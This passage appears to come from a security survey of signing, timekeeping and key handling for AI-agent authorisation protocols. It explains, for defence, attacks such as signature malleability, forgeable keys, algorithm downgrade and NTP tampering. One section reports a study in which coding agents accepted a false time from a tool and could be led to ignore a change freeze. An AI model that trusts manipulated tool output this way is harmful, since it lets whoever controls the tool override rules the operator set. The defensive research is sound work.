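Hash chains have a similar problem. Farley permits ECDSA with the P-256 curve and links each record to a digest of the whole previous record, including its signature. Someone with access to the stored records could replace s with n − s in one record's signature. The signature would still verify, but the digest in the next record would no longer match. Farley treats a new signature on unchanged content as a sign that the issuer signed it again, so an investigator could wrongly blame the issuer for the change.

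The usual remedy is the low-S rule, under which verifiers accept only the form with s ≤ n/2. Brömme notes that not every system enforces it. Bitcoin's main signing library produces the low form, but the consensus rules don't require it. Ethereum enforces the rule for transaction signatures, but the built-in function that smart contracts use to check signatures accepts both forms. A contract that checks an agent's payment approval therefore has to apply the rule itself.

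Lenient base64 decoding has the same effect without changing any numbers. The base64 text of an Ed25519 signature ends with four unused bits, so a lenient decoder accepts 16 encodings of the same signature, and one PCM grant could have 16 digests.

### Keys under which anyone can sign

Some public keys provide no protection at all. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R and a number S, and the verifier checks

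S·B = R + k·A

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key, and k is now a hash of R, A and the message. The curve has a neutral point that behaves like zero, so multiplying it by any number gives the neutral point again. If A is the neutral point, then R = neutral point and S = 0 satisfies the equation for every message.

The neutral point, used as a public key, is encoded as the byte `01` followed by 31 zero bytes, which looks unremarkable in a configuration file. Ghosh reports that many libraries don't check for it. A supplier could register this key for its agent, sign an order, and later point out that anyone could have produced the signature. The neutral point is one of eight small-order points, which give the neutral point when multiplied by 8. The other seven are nearly as unsafe as keys, because a forger can vary the message until k is a multiple of the point's order.

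ECDSA has a milder version of this problem with ordinary keys. Because the points R and −R share an x-coordinate, any signature on a given message verifies under two different public keys. The signer knows the secret number k, so they can calculate the private key for the second public key. A dishonest signer could register that key under another name and then dispute who signed.

To prevent this, the signed bytes should identify the signer. PCM messages contain the sender's identity, and Farley requires the issuer's identifier inside the signed payload. Ed25519 also includes the public key in the hash, which ties a signature to its key as long as the verifier rejects small-order keys.

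### Signatures that only some libraries accept

The Ed25519 standard, RFC 8032, lets a verifier check either the equation above or a version with both sides multiplied by 8. Both checks accept honest signatures, but a dishonest signer can add a small-order point to R before calculating S. Multiplying by 8 removes the extra point, so a library that does this accepts the signature, while one that uses the plain equation rejects it.

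A dishonest signing service could use this to issue an approval that the payment agent accepts and the auditor's software later rejects. A specification that requires "Ed25519 as in RFC 8032", as Farley's does, leaves this open. PCM specifies each check:

| PCM's rule | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The signature is exactly 64 bytes long | programs could treat extra bytes differently |
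| S is less than L, the order of B | anyone could add L to S and get a second valid signature |
| The public key is in its standard encoding, with a y-coordinate below 2²⁵⁵ − 19 | a weak key could get past a list of forbidden byte strings by using its other encoding |
| The public key is not a small-order point | anyone could sign any message |
| S·B = R + k·A holds without multiplying by 8 | two verifiers could disagree about a signature |
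| Base64 uses the standard alphabet, padding, no spaces, and zeros for unused bits | one signature could have several texts |
| The verifier stores at most one Ed25519 key per log name | it could be unclear which log signed a message |

A PCM message names its key by the log's name and a four-byte identifier. Someone could generate another key with the same identifier in about four billion attempts, but this would be harmless because the verifier uses the identifier only to select a key it already holds.

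If a library omits one of these checks, a designer can usually add it before calling the library. The equation is inside the library and can't be changed this way, so it should guide the choice of library. PCM's conformance vectors include a small-order key and non-standard base64, which teams using other protocols can reuse in their own tests.

### Type tags

An attacker can also misuse a genuine signature. Suppose a signing service issues grants and also signs any note that an agent asks it to log. Agent A submits a note that contains exactly the fields of a grant, with A as the subject and $12,000 as the limit. The service signs it as a note, and A presents it to B as a grant. The signature is valid because the service did sign those bytes.

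A type tag prevents this by including the kind of object in the signed bytes. PCM uses one key for messages, grants and checkpoints, so Ghosh has to show that no sequence of bytes can be valid as more than one of these. Messages and grants differ in the `t` field described earlier. Checkpoints have no `t` field, but every line in them ends with a line-feed byte. JCS never produces that byte, because it escapes line feeds inside text and puts no line breaks between fields.

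A designer should put the protocol's name, the type of object and a version number in the tag. The signing software should add the tag when it signs, and the verifier should add the tag it expects and never take it from the sender. If B is checking a grant, it verifies the signature with the grant tag, so a signed note fails verification.

Tags don't prevent reuse of an object of the right type in the wrong situation. Farley lets an outside authority sign a claim, such as that an organisation has the rights to certain data, and other organisations can then attach the claim to their records. The signed claim contains nothing about the tool, the policy or the decision, so it can appear in many records. Farley leaves the reader to judge whether the claim is relevant and recent enough. Adding the digest of the request to the signed claim would settle both questions, but the authority would have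 to sign again for every request.

### Who names the algorithm

Engineers call a protocol agile if it can change algorithms without a redesign. An agile protocol needs a way to tell the verifier which algorithm to use.

In Farley's design, each record includes the name of its signature algorithm. Implementations must support Ed25519 and may also support ECDSA with P-256. Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a newer scheme, for new deployments. The signature doesn't cover the algorithm's name, but Farley argues that this is safe because changing the name makes verification fail.

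That holds for these three algorithms if the software ties each key to one of them. Some early libraries for JSON Web Tokens, a common login format, did not. When a server held an issuer's RSA public key to check RSA signatures, an attacker could change the algorithm named in a token to HMAC, a keyed hash that uses the same secret to create and check a code. The attacker could then create the code using the public key as the secret. The library would check the code with the same key and accept the forged token.

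The safer rule is to store the algorithm with the trusted key and reject any record that specifies a different algorithm. Farley's published keys already include their type, so verifiers can follow this rule without any change to the records.

Even then, an attacker may be able to force a downgrade to a weaker algorithm. Suppose an issuer switches to ML-DSA-65 in March, but verifiers keep accepting its old Ed25519 key to check old records. Anyone who later learns to forge Ed25519 signatures can write a new record and forge the issuer's Ed25519 signature on it. Farley allows chains with mixed algorithms and tells verifiers to check each record independently, so the forged record would pass its signature check.

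Verifiers therefore need a cut-off after which they reject signatures made with the old key. They can't base it on the date in a record, because a forger can write any date. A position in the log works better, provided the verifier holds a checkpoint for that position that the forger can't replace.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent governance framework with interchangeable cryptography and compares it to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, in which client and server agree on algorithms. The comparison is limited because an auditor who reads a log three years later can't negotiate with anyone. In TLS both sides are present, and the current version authenticates the whole negotiation so they can detect interference. Both versions of Zhou's framework also rely on signatures that a large quantum computer could break, so an operator would still have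 to design and test a replacement.

PCM, by contrast, allows only one algorithm for messages and grants. An attacker therefore has no weaker option to choose, but changing what the service signs requires a new version of the protocol.

### Using an old and a new signature together

A hybrid scheme signs the same bytes with two algorithms, one old and one new, and requires both signatures to verify. A forger has to break both algorithms, so the scheme protects against a failure of the old one and against a flaw in the new one, which researchers have had less time to attack.

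If the verifier accepts either signature, a hybrid scheme is only as strong as the weaker algorithm. The same is true if the verifier relies on the message to determine whether both signatures are required, because a forger can leave out the second one. The requirement for both signatures has to be stored with the trusted keys.

In PCM, an operator can add a key for signing checkpoints with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built only from hash functions. Once a receiver stores that key, the receiver rejects any checkpoint that lacks a valid SLH-DSA signature, even if the Ed25519 signature is valid.

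Messages and grants still have only Ed25519 signatures, so they can be forged if Ed25519 is broken. Suppose someone learns to forge these signatures and finds Alice's real approval of a $200 limit in the log. The forger writes a grant for $12,000 that cites this approval. PCM's approval check compares the approval's identifier, the agent's session and the organisational unit with those in the grant. It doesn't compare the terms, because it relies on the grant's signature to protect them. All three fields match, so the check passes.

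A receiver can close this gap by requiring proof that Alice approved the exact call. PCM then compares the request's arguments with the ones committed in the log, which the SLH-DSA signature protects. A forger could only repeat a request Alice had approved, and a single-use request number would prevent that too.

### Sizes and speeds

ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are post-quantum schemes, meaning they should resist attackers with quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised both in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Each scheme comes in several sizes, and the table uses the two versions mentioned above. The speeds are rough figures for optimised software on one core of a server processor.

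| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Time to sign | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | tens of microseconds | about 0.1 ms |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | tens of microseconds | about 0.1 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | a few tenths of a millisecond | about 0.1 ms |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | hundreds of milliseconds | about 1 ms |

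Signature speed rarely limits agents. Zhou measured 97 microseconds for a verification based on Ed25519, and less than 0.02% overhead in pipelines of 5 to 20 agents that called real language models. Switching to ML-DSA would hardly change this. SLH-DSA is too slow for a busy service to sign every message, but fast enough to sign a checkpoint every ten seconds.

Size matters more. In Ghosh's measurements, a PCM message with one claim typically takes 4 to 6 kilobytes. The refund request carries three signatures by the service, on the message, the grant and the checkpoint. Replacing all three with ML-DSA-65 would add about 13 kilobytes in base64, making the message roughly three to four times as large. That is acceptable for a payment, but could be a burden for agents that exchange thousands of short messages.

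Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026) designed the governance system *MAGIQ* to address this problem. They argue that simply replacing the signatures in SAGA, where a central Provider enforces owners' contact rules, would add significant computation and communication. MAGIQ therefore uses post-quantum signatures to authorise a session and a method with less overhead to count the messages in it.

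Suppose an owner allows an agent to send 50 messages. The agent picks a random value and hashes it 50 times in a row, and the owner signs the final result. With its first message, the agent reveals the value from one step earlier, and the receiver hashes it once to check that it gives the signed result. The agent reveals the value before that with its next message, and after 50 messages it has none left to reveal. An outsider can't calculate the next value without finding a preimage of the last one revealed. Since a revealed value doesn't depend on the message, MAGIQ also links each message to a one-time signature or token, which shows who sent it.

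Avizheh and colleagues measured how much computation and communication MAGIQ and SAGA require and found MAGIQ practical, although SAGA uses classical signatures, which are smaller. They also prove MAGIQ secure against an attacker who has a quantum computer and controls the network and any number of agents. The proof assumes a trustworthy certificate authority and a Provider that follows the protocol. The cryptographic guarantees do not cover time limits, which depend on a trusted network clock.

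One of MAGIQ's building blocks is XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme in which the signer has a limited supply of one-time keys and must record which ones it has used. If an operator restores the signing server from a backup, the server may reuse some keys, and an attacker could combine two signatures made with the same key to forge a third. SLH-DSA doesn't require this record, so it is a safer default for a signing service.

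### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same algorithm can't remove them. The companies said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They moved their deadline for switching their own systems to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems switching earlier.

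They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised assuming that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. That is the right assumption for planning. It includes both Ed25519 and P-256, so switching between them would not help.

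The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already responded on 2 December. It told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists the main steps:

- make an inventory of public-key algorithms
- modernise the systems that issue and manage keys and certificates
- decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update
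- move TLS services to version 1.3 with approved settings.

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of which are widely used on websites. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for other federal systems from 2035 to 2030. Eight large technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

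The NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Otto also quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who recommended that most users take a measured approach and that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems move faster. An agent that can move money probably calls for the faster approach.

The post-quantum schemes carry some uncertainty too. Earlier the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical basis of ML-DSA and of ML-KEM, the matching standard for exchanging encryption keys. According to Otto, Anthropic said that the method does not break either scheme in practice, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. This research, which is separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement, is a good reason to use ML-DSA in a hybrid,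 and to use SLH-DSA where its size and speed allow. SLH-DSA depends only on a hash function, and a protocol like PCM already has to rely on SHA-256.

The security of RSA depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, so key length matters. NIST has not allowed US federal agencies to sign with 1,024-bit keys since the end of 2013. Its usual estimates imply that breaking a 2,048-bit key with known methods takes about four billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key. Agent protocols seldom sign with RSA, but the certificates and timestamp services they rely on often use it, so an inventory should record key lengths as well as algorithms.

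### What to do now with Ed25519 or P-256

Signatures and encryption face different risks. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, so the move to post-quantum TLS is urgent for confidential data. A forged signature works only if someone still accepts the algorithm when the forger presents it. The most urgent signatures are therefore those that people will rely on for years, and those whose verifiers are hard to update. The following order makes sense:

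1. List every signature the protocol depends on. Include grants, messages, checkpoints, witness countersignatures, timestamps, TLS certificates and software updates. For each one, note the algorithm, the key length, who verifies it, and how long people will rely on it.
2. Tighten the existing verifiers. Apply strict rules like PCM's, add the low-S rule for P-256, check the type tags, and store the algorithm with each trusted key. None of this needs new cryptography.
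3. Teach verifiers to check ML-DSA and SLH-DSA before any service starts to depend on them. Agents that work offline need the most time. Replace or isolate equipment that nobody can update.
4. Add an SLH-DSA signature to checkpoints. At one every ten seconds this takes at most 68 megabytes a day. It also covers every record already in the log, which matters because a signature added after an algorithm breaks is much weaker evidence about what came before.
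5. Limit what a forged grant could do. Shorter lifetimes don't help, because a forger can write any expiry date. The receiver should enforce its own maximum amount, and for large payments it should require proof that a person approved the exact call.
6. Require a second signature, with ML-DSA-65, on grants and then on messages. Grants come first because one forged grant can authorise many requests.
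7. Stop accepting new records that have only the old signature, from a stated position in the log. Until verifiers do this, a forger can ignore the new algorithm.

Steps 1 and 2 can start immediately, and PCM already supports step 4. Step 6 is harder for PCM because messages and grants would need a new protocol version. Until one exists, PCM users should rely on the limits in step 5. For systems that handle payments, the first half of 2027 is a reasonable target for the whole list, since the two companies that know most about the weaknesses chose it for themselves.

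## Choosing a source of time

A valid signature doesn't show when someone made it. The signer's software fills in a record's date from some clock, and anyone who steals the signing key can write any date. Which source of time to trust depends on what the protocol uses the time for.

### Four jobs for a clock

Agent protocols use time to end grants, refuse replays, keep revocation data fresh, and show afterwards when something happened. A wrong clock does different damage in each job:

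| Job | Slow clock | Fast clock | Clock that an attacker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending grants | expired grants keep working | grants end early | an old grant can work again |
| Refusing replays | new messages seem to come from the future, and delayed ones look fresh | new messages look old | old messages look fresh |
| Revocation | an outdated list looks current | a current list looks outdated | an outdated list can look current indefinitely |
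| Evidence | events look earlier than they were | events look later than they were | events can have any date |

Suppose Alice's grant ends at 13:00 and agent B's clock is ten minutes slow. If B compares the end time with its own clock, it keeps paying refunds until 13:10. If the clock is ten minutes fast, B stops at 12:50, which is inconvenient but safe.

In PCM, Ghosh instead compares the end time with the date the signing service put in the message, so that a later audit reaches the same answer. Even with perfect clocks, a message signed at 12:59 can lead to a payment at 13:04, because B accepts messages up to five minutes old.

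If B's clock is ten minutes slow, a new message seems to come from ten minutes in the future, and B refuses it. The shop would probably notice the refusals quickly. But B also accepts messages that are between 5 and 15 minutes old, so an attacker who controls the network could hold back a message signed at 12:59 and get B to pay at 13:14.

Comparing two clocks can't reveal an error they share. If one bad time server sets both clocks back ten minutes during the hour, Alice's one-hour grant lasts 70 minutes, and PCM's assumption that the clocks agree still holds. The signing service and its receivers should therefore get their time from different servers.

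### PCM's replay check

A PCM receiver keeps a list of nonces and a date called the floor for each sender. A sender is a signing key together with an agent's name, because two signing services may use the same name for different agents. After confirming that a message is addressed to it, the receiver does the following:

1. Reject the message if its date is impossible, such as one in month 13.
2. Reject it if its date differs from the receiver's clock by more than 300 seconds, or is earlier than the moment the receiver created its lists.
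3. Reject it if its date is no later than the sender's floor.
4. Reject it if its nonce is already in the sender's list.
5. Otherwise, add the nonce and date to the end of the list. Remove entries from the front while they are more than 300 seconds old. If more than 4,096 entries remain, remove the front ones and raise the floor to the latest date among them.

A message that doesn't match a schema the receiver holds skips step 5, so the sender can send it again once the receiver has the right schema.

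The limit of 4,096 entries affects only busy senders. At up to 13 messages a second, entries age out before the list fills. At 20 a second, the list covers only the last 205 seconds, so the receiver refuses a legitimate message that arrives four minutes late. This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping memory use fixed.

Step 5 removes entries based on the date in the message. Removing them 300 seconds after arrival would be simpler but unsafe. Suppose a message dated 12:04 arrives at 12:00 because the signing service's clock is four minutes fast. Its date stays within the window until 12:09, but the simpler version would remove the nonce at 12:05. Someone could then resend the message at 12:06 and get a second refund.

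PCM's own version fails if the receiver's clock moves backwards. Suppose B pays a refund at noon on Tuesday and deletes the message's nonce from its list a few minutes later. On Wednesday an attacker sets B's clock back to noon on Tuesday and resends the message. The message's date is within the window and its nonce isn't in the list, so B pays again. The floor doesn't help, because it rises only when the list is too long.

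Raising the floor whenever an entry leaves the list, including when it ages out, fixes this. The floor then blocks the old message even if the clock moves back. If the clock only moves forward, the change affects no decisions, because step 2 already rejects dates that old.

As described earlier, if a signing service's clock runs fast, someone can replay a message to a receiver that has restarted with empty lists. The receiver can prevent this by refusing every message dated up to 300 seconds after the restart. With correct clocks, this stops all payments for five minutes. A better design would accept messages dated up to five minutes in the past but only a few seconds in the future, since an honest message can arrive late but not early. The receiver would then need to refuse all messages for only those few seconds.

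Copies of a receiver are supposed to share these lists, but Ghosh's reference software keeps a separate set in each process. An operator who runs several copies must therefore route all of a sender's messages to the same copy.

Some receivers can reject repeated requests without using a clock. The receiver, B, can send agent A a fresh random number and accept only a signed request that contains it. B deletes the number once it accepts the request, so the same request can't work twice. This takes an extra exchange of messages, but it is a good choice for high-value payments when A and B are both online.

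### How long a revoked grant keeps working

Alice may want to end a grant before it expires, for example because she learns that the customer lied. The revocation has no effect until the verifier finds out about it. The longest that a revoked grant can keep working is roughly:

delivery time + maximum age of the verifier's data + remaining life of any credential already issued

Suppose B downloads a list of revoked grants at 12:00 and may use it for an hour. If Alice revokes her grant at 12:01, B can keep paying refunds under that grant for another 59 minutes.

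*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes grants that a user signs and publishes in a log before an agent starts work. It sets a default limit of one hour on cached revocation data. Nelson recommends checking for revocations every 60 seconds in real-time systems and every 300 seconds in batch systems. A verifier in offline mode skips the check, but the issuer of a grant can forbid offline use.

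*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a much faster method. The broker holds an organisation's cloud credentials and issues temporary ones for actions that a separate service has approved. Each approval contains the value of a global counter, and the broker refuses the approval if the counter has since changed. The broker fetches the counter every five seconds, discards the value after five seconds, and refuses requests if it can't get a new one.

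Increasing the counter cancels every outstanding approval, so this method suits an emergency better than the withdrawal of one grant. It also can't recall credentials that the broker has already issued. Even with the shortest session that Amazon's cloud service allows, an agent or thief with such a credential could use it for up to 15 minutes after the revocation. To limit the damage, He and Yu restrict what each credential can do and send requests through a proxy.

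| Design | Longest use after revocation, apart from delivery time |
|---|---|
| PCM, which has no revocation | up to 24 hours, plus the five-minute window |
| Nelson, offline mode | until the grant expires |
| Nelson, cached data | one hour by default |
| Nelson, regular checks | 60 or 300 seconds |
| He and Yu, before the broker issues a credential | 5 seconds |
| He and Yu, with an Amazon credential already issued | 15 minutes |

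A shorter limit makes the system more fragile. He and Yu's broker fetches a new value just as the old one expires, so a single slow reply can make the broker refuse valid requests. If it kept each value for 15 seconds, it could miss two replies without a problem, but an approval could then keep working for 15 seconds after it was revoked.

The verifier should measure the age of its data with a monotonic clock, which counts the time since the machine started and which nobody can set back. An attacker could keep an old list in use by repeatedly setting back an ordinary clock. On Linux, the usual monotonic clock stops while the machine sleeps, so a verifier on a laptop should use `CLOCK_BOOTTIME`, which keeps counting.

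The service should also publish a newly signed list on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed. Otherwise a verifier that receives no update can't tell whether nothing was revoked or an attacker is blocking the revocations.

### Getting the time from a network

An uncorrected computer clock typically gains or loses up to a few seconds a day, so normal drift takes months to reach ten minutes. Larger errors tend to come from a dead battery, a mistaken setting, or a virtual machine that resumes with an old time. Administrators can also change the clock on purpose, so its readings are weak evidence in a dispute with the machine's owner.

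Most machines correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The client notes the time t₁ when it sends a request and t₄ when the reply arrives. The server reports when it received the request (t₂) and when it replied (t₃). The client then estimates its error:

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to travel. NTP replies usually have no cryptographic protection, so anyone on the network path can change the times in them.

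*Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Aanchal Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) describes ways to change a client's clock or stop it from being updated. The standard NTP program refuses corrections of more than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. But many systems let it make one correction of any size when it starts, so an attacker on the network path between client and server can wait for a restart, or cause one, and then set any date. Even an attacker who couldn't see the traffic could stop a client from updating its clock by forging a message that made it contact the server less often.

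The ten-minute error in the refund example is below the 1,000-second limit, so an attacker on the network path could cause it without a restart. An agent system should therefore use a much lower limit, perhaps a few seconds, and alert someone when a server's time would require a larger correction.

Network Time Security (NTS), which the IETF standardised in 2020, authenticates the time server's replies. An attacker on the path can no longer change the times but can still delay one direction of the exchange. Delaying only the reply by one second makes the client's estimate wrong by half a second. Clients normally ignore servers with very long delays, which limits the error to about a second, and an error of that size is harmless for a one-hour grant.

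At startup, an NTS client checks the server's certificate, which has start and end dates, before it has the correct time. If its clock is badly wrong, it may reject a valid certificate or accept an expired one, so it first needs a roughly correct time from another source.

NTS authentication also doesn't help when the server itself is wrong, because the wrong time still passes the check. On 19 November 2012, two of the US Naval Observatory's public time servers, called tick and tock, gave the year as 2000 for just under an hour. Some Windows networks set their clocks back 12 years to match, and staff logins failed because the login system requires clocks to agree within a few minutes.

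NTP clients can compare several servers and ignore those that disagree with the majority. In this incident, a client that used tick, tock and one other server would have found that two of the three gave the year as 2000. Servers run by the same organisation should therefore count as one source. With one server from each of four independent organisations, three correct servers still form a majority if the fourth is wrong.

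Roughtime, a protocol Google introduced in 2016, lets a client prove that a server gave the wrong time. Each server signs its reply, which includes a random number from the client. The client derives the number for the next server from the previous server's reply, so the replies have a provable order. If a later reply contains a clearly earlier time, the client can show both replies to anyone as proof that at least one server was wrong. Roughtime is accurate only to within a few seconds, but that is enough to check grants or to give an NTS client its starting time.

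### Proving when a record existed

Synchronising a clock helps software make decisions in the present, but it gives an auditor no evidence of when a past record was written. A record timestamped 15:55 could have been written at that time by a system with a correct clock, or backdated by an operator the next day. An auditor may want to prove that a record existed by a certain time, or that it did not exist before a certain time.

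A timestamp authority signs a record's digest together with the time it received the digest. Under RFC 3161, the main standard, the authority often states the accuracy of that time too. If its clock and key are sound, the timestamp shows that the record existed by the stated time. The record may be much older, because an operator can keep it for a year before getting a timestamp.

In the European Union, a timestamp from a supervised provider can be "qualified". Courts then presume that the date and time are correct and that the data has not changed since, so anyone who disputes this has to bring evidence. The signing process is much the same as for other timestamps.

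Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a proxy that checks an agent's tool calls against signed permissions. The current design puts ordinary RFC 3161 timestamps on log checkpoints, and Racioppi plans to switch to qualified timestamps. One timestamp on a checkpoint covers every record in it, so the log needs far fewer timestamps than it would with one per record. Racioppi suggests shorter checkpoint intervals or a second signer to shrink the unprotected gap before each checkpoint.

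Witnesses can provide similar evidence. A PCM witness includes the time in its signature on a checkpoint, so every record that the checkpoint covers existed by that time, according to the witness's clock. A receiver that requires three witnesses can use the latest of their three times. This time is too early, which would favour the operator, only if all three witnesses dated their signatures too early.

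To show that a record did not exist before a certain time, its author has to include something that nobody could have known earlier. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a new random value every minute. A signed record that contains the 15:54 value can't be older than 15:54, provided the publisher didn't reveal the value in advance. If the auditor is involved from the start, the author can use a fresh random number from the auditor instead.

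Both methods together give a range. In Brömme's earlier example, the digest of an analyst's 15:55 approval reached an outside service only after the agent had acted. The evidence would be much better if the process worked like this:

1. The approval includes the random value from 15:54.
2. A timestamp authority signs the approval's digest at 15:56.
3. The executor refuses to act until it has this timestamp.
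4. The executor's record of the action includes the timestamp's digest.

An auditor can now show that the analyst's software signed the approval between 15:54 and 15:56, and that the executor wrote its record after the approval. But a dishonest executor could still act at 15:50 and write the record later. Proving that the approval came before the action therefore also requires an honest executor, or a separate record from the service that received the request.

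While a timestamp's signature scheme is still secure, an operator should get a new timestamp that covers both the record and the old timestamp, so that the old one stays useful after its scheme weakens.

### Putting events in order without the time

Sometimes only the order of events matters. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for agents with different owners that has no shared log or central clock. The protocol orders its signed records with a logical clock based on a method by Leslie Lamport, and uses physical time only for network deadlines.

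In Lamport's method, each agent keeps a counter, adds one for each event, and includes the counter in every message. The receiver takes the larger of its own value and the one in the message, then adds one. If an agent's counter is 3 when it receives a message carrying 7, it sets its counter to 8. Its later records therefore have higher numbers than the message that could have influenced them. However, a higher number doesn't prove influence, because a record numbered 9 may be unrelated to one numbered 8.

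AEP also gives each author a separate counter for its records. If an author signs two different records with the same number, anyone who has both can prove the conflict, and other agents may then block that author.

A logical clock doesn't measure real time, so it can't end a grant after one hour or show that an approval took place on Tuesday. Agents can also report false clock values. Under Lamport's basic rule, a malicious agent could push everyone's counter forward by sending a huge number. AEP agents stop passing on information about other agents once it is too old by the logical clock, so a jump could make good information look outdated. A protocol of this kind should limit how far one message can move the counter.

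| Source | What it provides | Who can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Host clock | the current time on one machine | the machine's administrator |
| NTP | the current time, usually within tens of milliseconds | the servers, or anyone on the network path |
| NTS | the current time with similar accuracy | the servers, or by about a second, someone who delays messages |
| Roughtime | a signed current time, within a few seconds | the servers, though their replies can prove a contradiction |
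| RFC 3161 authority | proof that a record existed no later than a given time | the authority, or someone with its key |
| EU qualified timestamp | the same proof, which courts presume correct | the supervised provider, or someone with its key |
| Witnessed checkpoint | the same proof for every record it covers | the required number of witnesses acting together |
| Public random value | proof that a record did not exist before a given time | the publisher of the value |
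| Logical clock | the order of connected events | agents that report false numbers |

### Whether agents believe a tool about the time

Language-model agents usually learn the date from text, either in their instructions or in a tool's output. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false text could mislead three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), all running GPT-6.1 Sol.

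In one test, a note contained a false date, and the agents had two tasks that depended on the date: renewing a certificate and respecting a ban on software changes. The false date affected none of the 30 runs, because the agents ran the `date` command and used the system clock. In another test, a tool returned a false time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs without checking another source. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date.

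Fifteen runs on one model can't establish an exact rate, but the result is clear enough to take into account in a design. An agent that asks a tool for the time will probably accept the answer, and an agent without access to a command line may have no other source to check. Someone who controls the tool could get the agent to treat a ban on changes as over while it is still in force.

Li and colleagues recommend that the software around the model supply the time through a channel the model can't override, and make any decision that depends on the time. PCM already does this for grants, because the signing service dates each message. The risk remains for rules that exist only in an agent's instructions, such as "do not deploy before Monday". An operator can turn such a rule into a condition of the grant. Racioppi, for example, lets a permission specify the hours when an agent may use it, and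 the proxy checks this without a language model.

### What to do without a verified timestamp

Nelson requires an RFC 3161 timestamp for every grant before the agent starts. If the authority is unreachable, the software may record the local time and mark it `UNVERIFIED_TIMESTAMP`, but the agent must not act on the grant, even if an operator accepts the risk.

The rule prevents an attack in which someone blocks the timestamp authority and then backdates a grant with the local clock. An override would give the attacker a way around the rule, since staff are most likely to use it during an outage. But the rule also lets anyone who can block the authority stop agents from using new grants. Each entry in the log of an agent's actions needs a timestamp too, so an outage may also stop work under existing grants.

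More authorities reduce the problem. Suppose each one is unreachable 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and that their failures are independent:

| Rule | Time without a valid timestamp | Wrong authorities needed to mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 8.8 hours a year | 1 |
| Either of two | 32 seconds a year | 1 |
| Both of two | 17.5 hours a year | 2 |
| Two of three | 95 seconds a year | 2 |

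Requiring times from two of three authorities is the best choice here, since it survives one outage and one wrong clock. The verifier should also check that the two times are close together. The failures won't be fully independent, because losing the operator's own internet connection can cut off all three authorities at once.

A verifier still can't learn the current time from a verified timestamp on the grant, and Nelson's draft is unclear about where the verifier should get it. According to the text, verifiers should check a grant's time limits against the timestamp in the log, so that an agent can't extend a grant by changing its local clock, but the sample algorithm uses a function called `NOW()` without specifying where its value comes from. If a programmer used the grant's own log timestamp, the grant would never expire, because that timestamp never changes. If the programmer used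 the local clock, the agent might be able to change it. The timestamp on the new action's log entry would be safer, though it requires contacting an authority before each action.

Nelson also recommends allowing up to 300 seconds for differences between clocks. This adds about 8% to a one-hour grant, but a one-minute grant could last six minutes. With NTS and several independent servers, an allowance of a few seconds is realistic.

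For payments and deletions, it makes sense to follow Nelson's rule and refuse to act. For an agent that only reads a calendar, an outage could easily do more harm than a slightly wrong time. Nelson permits read-only actions when both the timestamp authority and the service that checks the agent's hardware are down, but doesn't clearly permit them when only the timestamp authority is down. An operator should decide this in advance for each type of action and put the decision in the signed policy, where neither the agent nor a hurried administrator can change it during an outage.

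## Keeping signing keys and deciding which public keys to believe

Anyone who can use the signing service's private key can produce grants and records that pass nearly every check described so far. An attacker can copy the key and sign anything, on any machine, until verifiers stop accepting the key, or can misuse it in place by getting the program or device that holds it to sign something it shouldn't. Copying usually does more lasting damage, because the attacker can keep forging signatures after the operator has removed them from the system. Most products for storing keys are good at preventing copying but do much less to prevent misuse.

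### From generation to destruction

The best place to generate a key is inside the device that will use it, because then no other copy exists. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, note that a device can also import an existing key and then refuse to export it, but this protects the key less because earlier copies may survive elsewhere.

Generating keys also requires good random numbers. From 2006 to 2008, a mistake in Debian's version of the OpenSSL library left only 32,768 possible keys for each key type and length on a given kind of machine, so attackers could list them all. Hardware can have the same problem. In 2017, researchers showed that outsiders could work out RSA private keys generated by some widely used Infineon security chips.

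The operator then has to decide whether to back up the signing key. Losing an encryption key can make years of data unreadable, but losing a signing key is much less serious, because old signatures still verify and the operator can publish a new public key. A key that a service uses every day therefore seldom needs a backup, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A root key that verifiers store for years does need a backup, because replacing it means updating every verifier.

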